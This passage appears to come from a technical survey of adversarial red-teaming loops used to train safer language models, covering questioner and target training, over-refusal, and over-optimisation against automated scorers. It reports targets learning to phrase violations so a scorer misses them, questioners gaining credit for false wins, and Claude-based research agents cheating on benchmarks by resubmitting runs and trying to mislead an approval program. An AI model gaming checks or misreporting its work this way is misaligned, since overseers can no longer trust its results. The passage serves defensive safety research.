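Here π is the target in training, π₀ is its version from the previous round, and η sets how far the scores can move it. Suppose the chatbot could instead have given the cautious reply "The desk decides each case", and that this conversation ends with a referral that scores 0.9, while the other ends in a broken promise that scores 0.2, a difference of 0.7. With η at 1, the expression is zero when training has multiplied the ratio of the cautious reply's probability to the other reply's by e^0.7, or about two.

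A single continuation is a noisy measure of a reply's quality, because a good reply can lead to a bad ending by chance. The usual alternative is to train another model to predict how conversations will end, but the team considered such predictions too unreliable over several turns. Their method processes about 20% more text than training on the last turn alone (the paper's figure is 17% because it divides the extra text by the new total).

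For comparison, the team retrained the same targets with MART and HARM, the 2024 system that chose the most damaging question at each turn. The first row below gives the share of 200 harmful goals that their final questioner achieved against Zephyr. The next two rows are results from public safety tests, and AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness.

| | Before | HARM | MART | MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
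| MTSA's own questioner (lower is safer) | 74.5 | 52.5 | 48.5 | 23.5 |
| BeaverTails (lower is safer) | 24.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| CoSafe (lower is safer) | 41.2 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| AlpacaEval (higher is more helpful) | 78.4 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

The largest gap is in the first row, where MTSA has an advantage because its target trained against earlier versions of the same questioner. MTSA's smaller lead on the public tests is more informative. The success rates of two multi-turn attack methods from other research groups also fell against the MTSA-trained Zephyr, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. The team did not report how the MART and HARM versions fared against these attacks.

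Longer conversations remain largely untested. The target's replies were most harmful on the third turn, and by the eighth they were milder than on the first. A target that resists this questioner for eight turns may do so only because the later questions are weaker.

### Training as a game with pairwise comparisons

MART updates the two models once per round, after collecting a large batch of data. AdvGame, first released in December 2025, instead updates both after every small batch, so that each adapts to the latest version of the other (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, 2026). Unlike the earlier Self-RedTeam system, AdvGame uses separate weights for the questioner and the target. Paulus and colleagues argue that a single model able to write harmful attacks cannot also be a safe target.

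The questioner starts from a plain request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it in two ways. The target gives two replies to each version, and a judge model picks the better reply in each pair without scoring either one. The better reply is the one that more successfully steers the person to safe, related information if the request is harmful, or does more of what the person asked if it is harmless.

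The questioner also learns from comparisons. The judge looks at the target's better reply to each rewritten question and decides which question did more damage. A question therefore has to spoil even the better reply. A separate yes-or-no check tests whether each rewritten question keeps the meaning of the original, and a question that fails cannot beat one that passes.

Paulus and colleagues reward the questioner for confusing the target about which kind of request it has received. The questioner wins on a harmful request if the target complies, and on a harmless one if the target refuses. The researchers rejected the obvious alternative, a zero-sum reward that reverses the target's preferences, because the questioner could win by making the target produce nonsense, which is a bad reply to any request.

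For the library, half of the questioner's work would be to find innocent questions that the chatbot wrongly refuses. For example, a chatbot that has learned to refuse requests that come with hospital stories might also refuse "My mother is in hospital, so can I return her books for her?" Training would then teach it to answer such questions.

The comparisons feed into direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs without first building a reward model. The penalty for each pair is

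−log σ( β × ( log(π(*y*₁) / π₀(*y*₁)) − log(π(*y*₂) / π₀(*y*₂)) ) ),

where *y*₁ is the better reply, *y*₂ the worse one, π the model in training and π₀ its starting version. This is the pairwise penalty for reward models with a different quantity in place of the scores, namely how much more likely the model has become to write each reply. At the start nothing has changed, so the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the penalty falls to 0.63 at the paper's β of 0.1.

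The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared them with the original models and with Self-RedTeam. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a reply that GPT-4o labeled harmful. All four test sets contain attacks written or generated in advance.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
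| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 9.8% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 2.1% |

AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Llama on DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts, 42% of which still succeeded. General knowledge barely changed in either model.

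Attacks that adapt to the target are a harder test. Two methods that revise readable questions after each failure succeeded on 45.0% and 48.8% of HarmBench goals against the original Qwen, and on 7.2% and 10.0% after AdvGame training. A method that searches for unreadable character strings still succeeded on 25.3% after AdvGame training, slightly more often than against the version trained with Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's questioner writes only readable text, so its target was not trained on such strings.

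The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Qwen as the target.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Questioner learns only the required format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Replies come from the latest weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The last row shows the effect of dropping the running average of each model's recent weights. The full method uses this average to generate the replies for training, which smooths out sudden changes. Dropping it hurt the results most. Replacing comparisons with separate scores also hurt them a lot, which supports the team's view that judges rank two replies more reliably than they grade one.

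Training the questioner to attack mattered least, even though it is supposed to be central to AdvGame. Without it, the target was nearly as safe on HarmBench, although twice as many WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. Much of AdvGame's benefit therefore seems to come from training the target on rewritten requests with a good training signal, whether or not the questioner improves. A small developer could reasonably try the method without questioner training first.

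### Joint reinforcement learning

Paulus and colleagues also tried the group-relative update in AdvGame, with a judge that scored each reply, and found it unstable. In June 2026, Microsoft researchers reported better results with it in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. In their method, AdvGRPO, the questioner and target take turns training for ten steps while the other stays fixed.

A GPT-4.1 judge gives each reply three marks from 0 to 10: *a* for how closely it does what the harmful goal asked, *c* for how harmful its content is, and *d* for how detailed it is. The questioner's attack reward is

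*a*(*c* + *d*) / 200,

which runs from 0 to 1. Because relevance multiplies the other two marks, a harmful but irrelevant reply earns nothing. This deals with the problem of the library's questioner getting credit on the fee goal for a leaked borrowing record.

Adding the harm and detail scores has a drawback, because either can earn attack reward without the other. Suppose the chatbot explains at length how to appeal against a fee and promises nothing. The judge might give it 6 for relevance, 0 for harm and 9 for detail, for an attack reward of 0.27. On harmful goals the target earns one minus the attack reward, so this useful reply would earn it 0.73, while a one-line refusal scored 0 for relevance would earn 1. On such goals the formula slightly favours terse refusals, whereas AdvGame's judge ranks a helpful alternative higher. How much this matters depends on how the judge scores relevance.

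Harmless prompts make up half of each training batch and discourage the target from refusing everything. The reward for these prompts is relevance times detail, divided by 100. A target that refused everything would get a reward close to 1 on the harmful half and close to 0 on the harmless half.

Training has to include harmless prompts from the start, because once the target refuses all of them, every reply earns zero reward and the group-relative update provides no training signal.

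A similar imbalance can stop the target from learning about attacks. When both models started untrained, the target quickly won, since turning away weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The researchers therefore trained the questioner alone first. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target, they report these results:

| | Before | 7-billion-parameter questioner | 14-billion-parameter questioner |
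|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful replies | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful replies | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN, harmful replies | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest, harmful replies | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

The larger questioner produced a safer target on all four tests. But each column comes from a single training run, and results varied a good deal between repeat runs. In a separate experiment with three runs per version, an average of 21.8% of replies on WildJailbreak were harmful with the questioner's head start (standard deviation 5.4 points) and 32.1% without it (standard deviation 16.9 points). The head start probably helps, but three runs per version are too few to be sure when results vary this much.

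The comparison with AdvGame is also unreliable. The Microsoft researchers copied AdvGame's results from the AdvGame paper but scored their own targets with different classifiers. The original Qwen2.5-7B, which should score the same in both papers, produced harmful replies to 18.8% of HarmBench prompts in one and 31.6% in the other. AdvGame still has lower rates of harmful replies on WildJailbreak and DAN and may well be the stronger defence, but the size of its lead is unknown.

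The target trained with AdvGRPO was weakest against DAN, and the researchers suspect this was because the questioner's attacks varied too little. The questioner put nearly every request in a similar fictional setting, so the target got little training on anything else. The researchers tried two techniques that keep a model's word choice random. One made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered attack success by about ten points, and the other changed almost nothing. Neither produced new kinds of attack.

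Although the same work also trains questioners for several turns, these targets practised only on single-turn attacks.

### How much the targets over-refuse

A test of ordinary helpfulness can miss over-refusal. Ge and colleagues tested the target on 480 everyday questions about subjects such as education and relationships, and found it 3% to 4% less helpful after the fourth round than after the first. Hardly any of these questions would look suspicious, so a target that had begun to refuse innocent questions about medicines or locks could still have done well.

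Later teams use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, one such set, includes questions such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. WildJailbreak has both a harmless and a harmful section. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each target answered before and after training.

| Target and method | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 100% to 94.4% | 82.4% to 81.2% |
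| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame | 98.8% to 69.9% | 84.4% to 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGRPO, 7-billion questioner | 99.2% to 95.6% | 95.6% to 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGRPO, 14-billion questioner | 99.2% to 88.8% | 95.6% to 93.6% |

Paulus and colleagues describe AdvGame's loss of compliance as slight, which is fair for Qwen. But Llama ended up refusing about three in ten of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, even though its questioner earned rewards for exposing this fault. The same model became more willing to answer XSTest prompts, so a developer who ran only XSTest would have concluded that over-refusal had decreased.

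In AdvGRPO, the larger questioner made the target safer but also lowered its compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts by nearly seven points. Some of the extra safety may therefore come from refusing more prompts that look like attacks, including harmless ones.

The harm to users depends on how common each kind of message is. Suppose the library's chatbot receives 100 attempts to get a fee cancelled and 1,000 innocent questions about fees, and training cuts its broken promises from 30 to 5. If its refusals of innocent questions rose as much as Llama's did on WildJailbreak, it would refuse 289 more of them. The library would probably prefer the old chatbot, because training would have prevented only 25 broken promises at 40 pence each. If each failure instead revealed another reader's loans, the decision would be harder.

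MTSA's evidence on over-refusal is contradictory. According to the text, the retrained target's rate of wrong refusals rose by 5.62%. But in the results table the rate falls, with XSTest scores (lower is better) going from 0.283 to 0.231 for Zephyr and from 0.340 to 0.252 for Llama. A reader can't rely on either result without knowing how the two measurements differ.

Developers have several defences against needless refusals. A helpfulness threshold like MART's keeps bare refusals out of the training data, but only for the adversarial questions in the loop. Mixing in harmless prompts, as MTSA and AdvGRPO do, trains the target to answer other questions. These prompts help most when they resemble the attacks. A thousand questions about opening hours would do little to stop the library's chatbot from refusing every question that mentions a hospital. AdvGame's questioner can automatically produce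 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, but the Llama result shows that this doesn't always work. Whichever defence it uses, the library should keep a few hundred harmless fee questions out of training and report the share answered alongside the share of broken promises.

### Coaching without retraining

A model can also do better without any change to its weights if useful text is added to its input. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this for mathematics problems and simple text games. As in CPMöbius, the coach is rewarded when the other model succeeds, and the tests concern reasoning, not safety.

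The model being coached, which the paper calls the actor, first attempts a problem. The coach reads the attempt and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to try next. The actor then tries again with the note. Reinforcement learning updates the coach, using the correctness of the second attempt as the reward, while the actor's weights stay frozen.

In FrozenLake, a game where the player must cross a grid without falling into holes, a small Qwen3 model succeeded 7.4% of the time alone, 23.4% with notes from an untrained coach, and 65.4% with notes from a trained one. The gains in mathematics were smaller. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 67.7% alone, 74.4% with an untrained coach, and 78.6% with a trained one.

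The actor model did not change between scoring 7.4% and reaching 65.4%, and without the note its success rate is 7.4% again. The higher figure measures the actor, the coach and a second attempt together. In the notation used for conversations, the uncoached test samples a reply *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the question. The coached test samples it from *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*), where *e* is the note, and this second distribution does not determine the first.

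The same applies to a safety score. Suppose the library's chatbot cancels the fee, a coach writes "Only staff can cancel fees, even after a hospital stay", and the chatbot gets the next attempt right. If this works for 95 of 100 questions, the library has learned that its chatbot can follow a good reminder. Readers who use the chatbot without the reminder will still get the broken promises, and notes that a coach writes after a failed attempt can't protect a reader who has already seen the first reply. To claim the 95%, the library has to include the reminder in the public version and test that version on new questions.

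In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) also have a coach write advice, but they use it to change the model's weights. The coach compares a reply with a list of criteria and writes general guidance for similar tasks. A copy of the model, called the teacher, reads this guidance, but the model being trained does not. At each word of the model's reply, training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the KL divergence between them. If the guidance raises the teacher's probability of opening with "Only staff" from 20% to 80%, the model learns to open that way more often without reading any guidance.

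After this training the coach is no longer needed, so a score describes the model itself. On open-ended requests from real users, Qwen3-8B rose from 78.1 to 80.0 out of 100 when the same model supplied the advice, compared with 79.2 for reinforcement learning on a single score per reply. These tests measure general writing quality and instruction-following, not safety.

The method can also damage the model's other abilities. When Ye and colleagues replaced the teacher with the latest version of the model after each pass through the data, the score rose further, to 80.7, but accuracy on a separate test of following precise instructions fell from 83.5% to 74.9%. Mixing in general prompts raised that accuracy to 79.9%.

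MART's first round used a simpler form of the same idea. The target wrote safer replies when its prompt included an instruction, and the team then trained it to give those replies without the instruction. A library whose reminder works could do the same, and would then have to test the retrained chatbot without the reminder.

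## Over-optimisation against the scorer: how it arises and how to detect it

Training rewards whatever the scorer rates well, even when the scorer is wrong, so it can reward the questioner for false positives and a retrained target for false negatives.

Suppose the library's scorer flags any reply that contains the words "cancel the fee". The questioner could learn to ask "Can you confirm whether you're able to cancel the fee?", because the scorer flags even the correct answer, "No, I can't cancel the fee". This raises the reported failure rate. The chatbot could learn to write "consider it sorted", which lowers the reported rate because it breaks the rule without using the flagged words. If both models are in training, the two errors partly offset each other, so a steady rate is not evidence that the scorer still works.

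The target can cause a false score more directly than the questioner can, because it writes the text that the scorer reads. The questioner can affect the score only by influencing the target's answers, unless the scorer also reads the questions.

### False successes from repeated attempts

Repeated attempts produce false successes even if nobody trains anything. Suppose the library's chatbot never breaks the fee rule and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *n* attempts is

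1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. A library that tests 50 goals with 100 attempts each, and counts a goal as achieved after a single flag, would report about 32 failures in a chatbot that has none. To bring the chance down to 5% per goal, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one reply in 2,000.

Real errors tend to cluster on particular goals. In the extreme case, the scorer always errs on one goal in a hundred and never on the others. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but only 1% of goals would show a false success, however many attempts the library made. Staff can read a few flagged replies from each goal to see how clustered the errors are.

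Picking the best of many noisy measurements has a similar effect. Suppose the library saves 150 versions of its questioner, each with a true success rate of 40%, and measures each rate with a random error whose standard deviation is five percentage points. The highest-scoring version will appear to succeed about 53% of the time.

Training then makes false successes more common. In the earlier group of twelve attempts, the one success received an advantage of 2.28. A false alarm with the same score would receive the same advantage, and the questioner would learn to repeat it.

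### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how far a language model can be optimised against an imperfect scorer before its replies stop getting better. Collecting enough human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored its replies with the gold model.

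They tried two methods of optimisation, best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* replies to a prompt and the scorer picks the one it rates highest, so no weights change. For both methods, *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting version. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

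True quality, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these laws:

- best-of-*n* selection: *d*(*a* − *bd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *a* describes how quickly quality first improves, and *b* describes how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. The team fitted both numbers separately for each method.

The best-of-*n* law expands to *ad* − *bd*², which has slope *a* − 2*bd*. The slope is zero at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where true quality peaks at *a*²/(4*b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, true quality peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of *d*² = 6.25. Reaching that divergence requires choosing from about 1,400 replies.

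| Replies to choose from | *d* | True quality | True quality if *b* were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| About 147 | 2 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| About 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 1.20 | 3.00 |

Going from 147 replies to 22,000 takes 150 times as much work and yields the same true quality. The small scorer's ratings don't show this, because they kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*.

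The slope of the reinforcement learning law is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so the law peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the peak is at *d* ≈ 2.7, where true quality is about 1.36. The law probably fails for very small *d*, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* law using data on up to 1,000 replies per prompt. They then tested it in an experiment with up to 60,000, and it predicted the result well.

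They also considered why quality falls. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. A reply that scores *s* above average then has an expected true quality of

*s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

above average. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is real. But true quality never falls as the score rises, so this kind of noise can't explain the downturn. The team attributes it mainly to replies unlike those on which the scorer trained. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the scorer may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

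Larger scorers were less prone to over-optimisation. More training data also helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. The size of the language model mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter model reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

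The finding on KL penalties matters most for training a questioner. At a given KL divergence, penalising the language model for moving away from its starting model raised its score from the small scorer but did not measurably improve its true quality. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend heavily on the training settings. A penalty can still help keep questions varied, which is why DeepMind used one, but a developer shouldn't count on it to correct a faulty scorer.

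### How much labelled data the optimisation can use

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While *K* is the smaller term, further optimisation can help. Once *K* passes log *M*, the labels hold too little information to support more, and the developer risks over-optimisation.

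Additional labels therefore bring quickly diminishing returns, because doubling *M* adds only 0.69 to log *M*. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 40%. The formula leaves out constants, including how informative a label on one prompt is about replies to another, so a library with 10,000 comparisons can't simply set *K* to log 10,000, or 9.2.

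To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true quality and one based on log *M* explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The √log *M* curve fitted significantly better for the larger scorers. Curves based on *M* or √*M* fitted far worse for every scorer, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

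The team only selected or reweighted replies that a fixed language model had already written. They did not train the model or use human preferences, and they name both as future work.

### What changes with two trained models

Both sets of experiments optimise one model against a fixed scorer on prompts that the optimisation doesn't affect. In a questioner loop, training changes the prompts, so the target's replies can become very unlike the scorer's training data even if the target's weights never change. In that case, the target's KL divergence from its starting version would stay at zero.

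If the target also trains, there are two divergences, and the laws don't cover how to combine them. Even for a single model, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-*n* to reach the same quality. A team can therefore learn little about when to stop its questioner from a peak that another team measured at a divergence of 6.

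The correct label is also less certain in a safety loop. The gold model's scores were correct by definition, but the library has to work out whether "I'm sure the desk will cancel it" breaks its rule. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also doubt that their models were capable enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and warn that the laws may not hold for models that are.

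The general pattern should still hold, since none of these differences makes the scorer harder to exploit. The scorer's ratings can keep rising after real improvement has stopped, and detecting this requires a separate measurement.

### MART's scorer and its human raters

MART, Meta's four-round loop, allows a test for over-optimisation on real models. The same safety model chose the target's training replies and measured the result. Ge and colleagues recognised that the target might learn to satisfy that model, so they also had people judge replies on two test sets. The table gives the share of replies judged unsafe.

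| Target | SafeEval, people | SafeEval, scorer | Anthropic Harmless, people | Anthropic Harmless, scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before MART | 17.2% | 31.4% | 12.1% | 26.7% |
| After MART | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| ChatGPT | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat-70b | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

On SafeEval, violations fell by 85% according to the scorer and by a little over half according to people. The scorer also went from flagging more replies than people did to flagging fewer. If both judged the same 752 replies, the scorer flagged at least 107 harmless replies before training and missed at least 24 unsafe ones afterwards.

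The scorer's error rates must have changed along with the target to produce this switch. After training, the scorer flagged 4.8% of replies while people called 8.0% unsafe, so it caught at most 60% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged at most 5.2% of the safe ones. With those rates, it would have flagged no more than 15% of the original target's replies, but it flagged 31.4%.

The scorer's violation rate was 60% of the human raters' rate for the MART target, but it was also only about half their rate for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which MART never trained. The gap for the MART target looks like over-optimisation, but the scorer may instead miss the milder violations that remain in any model with safety training. Llama 2-Chat is a less useful comparison because the scorer came from the Llama 2 project, which probably used it to train that model.

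Results on the second test set, Anthropic Harmless, also count against a strong claim of over-optimisation. The scorer still flagged more of the MART target's replies there than people did. If the target had learned a general way to get unsafe replies past the scorer, people should have flagged more replies than the scorer on this set too.

The scorer overstated MART's improvement on both test sets, but human ratings confirmed that a good part of it was real. It is still unclear whether the target had learned to exploit the scorer. A developer could test this by training a second copy of the target on replies chosen by a different scorer, then having both scorers and a group of people rate both copies. If each scorer gave unusually favourable ratings to the copy trained on its own choices, that would be much better evidence of exploitation than a gap between one scorer's ratings and people's.

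### False wins in the bank's loop

The Commonwealth Bank study has direct evidence that a judge rewarded a questioner for failures that did not happen. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had to decide whether each reply broke a particular policy. Liu and colleagues found 274 wins in which the judge's written explanation suggested that it had credited some other fault. One author compared each reply with the goal and its success criterion, and found that none had achieved the goal.

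They then gave the same cases to TypeSafe Jev, a commercial model built to make yes-or-no decisions, which rejected 223 of them (81%). The team had picked the cases because they looked suspicious, so neither number gives the judge's error rate over all attacks. Only one reviewer checked the cases, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

The set contains no genuine wins either, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100% on it. On ordinary recorded attacks, Jev accepted only 66.5% of the wins that Opus had credited. The wins it rejected may include both false wins and real ones that it missed. If most were real, replacing the judge with Jev would discard up to a third of the questioner's successes. Another candidate, a small model the team trained on Opus's verdicts, agreed with Opus on 92.3% of held-out attacks, but a model can reach high agreement partly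 by copying the judge's mistakes.

The study doesn't show that the questioner had learned to produce false wins, and Liu and colleagues say that a judge's error doesn't prove this. Proof would require that, over the rounds, either the share of wins that are false rises or the questions that lead to them become more common.

The questioner has an easier shortcut in another of the bank's tests, where it must write a message that contains a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, in a form that a detector overlooks. If it leaves the data out, the detector finds nothing and the questioner appears to have succeeded. The loop therefore gives no credit unless the exact value is in the message. A literal match can get this check wrong by rejecting a number that the questioner has disguised but a person could still read. Jev made the check more accurately than the alternatives. On 800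 messages from the questioner, it missed the value in 3% of the messages that contained it and accepted 2.5% of those that didn't. A method that transcribed an image of the message and then looked for a match missed 19%.

### Cheating by automated researchers

A questioner trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a scorer without planning to. An AI agent that reads its scores and can run code may look for loopholes on purpose. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) provides evidence of this.

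The researchers had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small models. Each agent wrote a method, used it to train a model, received a score on several benchmarks, and tried to improve the score. Like a questioner, the agents make many attempts to raise a score that is a proxy for something else, though they play neither role in a questioner loop.

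A monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model, which makes replication the rational move". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that had to approve their methods. Some cases fall into more than one category.

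Resubmitting a method can raise its best score by chance, just as the best of 150 equally good questioners looks better than it is. Resubmission was the only form of cheating that worked. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the researchers report as their results came from cheating.

The 2.4% is a rate of detected cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. The monitor's final reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share blind spots with the agents it was checking.

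### Human checks in every round

The most dependable way to detect over-optimisation is to have people read a sample of replies from every round without seeing the scores. Suppose the library's staff read 50 flagged replies after every fifth round of training the questioner.

| Round | Replies flagged by the scorer | Flags confirmed by staff | Estimated real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 40 of 50 | 16% |
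| 10 | 35% | 38 of 50 | 27% |
| 15 | 50% | 30 of 50 | 30% |
| 20 | 65% | 20 of 50 | 26% |

The scorer's figure more than triples, while the estimated real rate levels off by round 15. With 50 replies per check, staff can be confident that precision has fallen since round 5, but not that real failures became rarer after round 15, because the real rate in round 20 could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 35%. The drop in precision is reason enough to stop and look at what the false alarms have in common.

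Checking a retrained target takes more work because its training favours false negatives, the unsafe replies that the scorer passes. Staff therefore have to read replies that passed, most of which are safe. Including some older replies with settled labels shows whether the readers have become stricter or more lenient. The bank's audit would have been more informative if it had similarly mixed suspected false wins with ordinary ones.

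### Held-out scorers and early stopping

A held-out scorer is cheaper than human raters and can rate every reply. If scores from the loop's own scorer keep rising while those from the held-out scorer level off, the model may be over-optimising against the loop's scorer. The change in the gap matters more than its size, because two scorers can disagree by a constant amount for harmless reasons. Ge and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT and GPT-4 provide a useful baseline because they show the gap for models that were not trained in the loop.

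The held-out scorer has to make different mistakes from the scorer in the loop. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that published scorers often fail on the same replies, so two similar classifiers could both show progress that isn't real. NVIDIA took a better approach by using pattern-matching detectors to check a questioner trained on a judge's rubrics, although those detectors had their own faults.

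A scorer also stops being held out once somebody uses it to make a choice. For each fault, Chen and colleagues had their agents optimise against three to five benchmarks and kept one more hidden from them. Because the researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they treated it as part of the selection and ran Anthropic's Petri audit as the final test. They also found that optimising against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised.

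Early stopping means keeping the version from before the real improvement ended. It takes almost no extra work if the developer saves a version every few rounds, but it depends entirely on the measurement used to find the peak. The developer can't use the loop's own scorer for this, because its ratings keep rising. If the library picks round 15 from the staff's confirmed figures, it also needs new questions and new labels to estimate how good that version is. Early stopping doesn't fix the faulty scorer, so the next run will go wrong in the same way.

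### Updating the scorer

Retraining the scorer on recent replies deals with the cause, because it gives the scorer examples of what the other two models now write. Gao and colleagues worked out what their law would predict if a developer split the same total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and trained a new scorer for each. True quality would increase by

*bd* log *k*.

In the reinforcement learning example, with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 2.7, four stages would add about 1.9 to a true quality of 1.36. The calculation assumes that every new scorer is as hard to exploit as the last and that distances add up. The team tested neither assumption. The calculation also assumes fresh labels from the source of truth, which for the library is its staff.

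*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retrains the scorer in every cycle with almost no human labelling, after updating the questioner and then the target. The scorer sorts replies into unsafe replies, plain refusals, and safe replies that also help, which earn the target −1, 0 and 1 respectively. The scorer's new training labels come from a majority vote among several other models.

The scorers improved, but two remained poor. On the team's own set of 3,000 examples, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4-billion-parameter scorer and from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 97.0% to 98.2%, and the team doesn't explain why it was so far ahead. The test replies may be easier to score than those in real use, because the set contains only replies on which two labelling methods agreed.

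Tan and colleagues compared the full loop with a version that trained only the questioner. Because that version removed the updates to both the target and the scorer, it is hard to tell how much the scorer updates contributed. They measured the questioner's success with an outside judge, GPT-5.2, and the largest questioner's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68%. The use of an outside judge makes it less likely that this gain came from fooling the loop's own scorer.

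Labels from a panel of models will contain any error that all the models share. If every model on the panel passes "consider it sorted", the updated scorer will learn to pass it too, and the target will be rewarded more for writing it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed loop may amplify such errors over time.

In ARES, Liang and colleagues collect cases in which the scorer, a reward model, gave a high score to a harmful reply. They fine-tune the reward model on these cases before training the target against it, because an unrepaired reward model would go on rewarding the same replies. The fine-tuning data also includes general examples and harmless requests that look suspicious, so that the repaired model doesn't simply give everything a low score.

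Repairing both models gave better results. The target gave safe replies to 95% of HarmBench prompts after both repairs, compared with 86% when the team trained it against the original reward model. The double repair used 4,000 samples and the other version 3,000, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the double repair reached 91% with only 2,000. Wrong refusals on XSTest were almost the same, at 10% and 9%.

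A second search for failures succeeded on 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5% in the first. This is a large improvement against this questioner but weaker evidence about others, since both models had trained on the kinds of attack it writes. Liang and colleagues argue that their method avoids a circular dependence on the judge, because the target trains against the repaired reward model and the judge only helps to find failures. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a harmful reply that the judge labels safe never enters the repair data as a failure of the target, and the judge could make the same mistake in the second search. People agreed closely with the judge on 100 replies, but those came from the first search, before the repair changed the target's replies.

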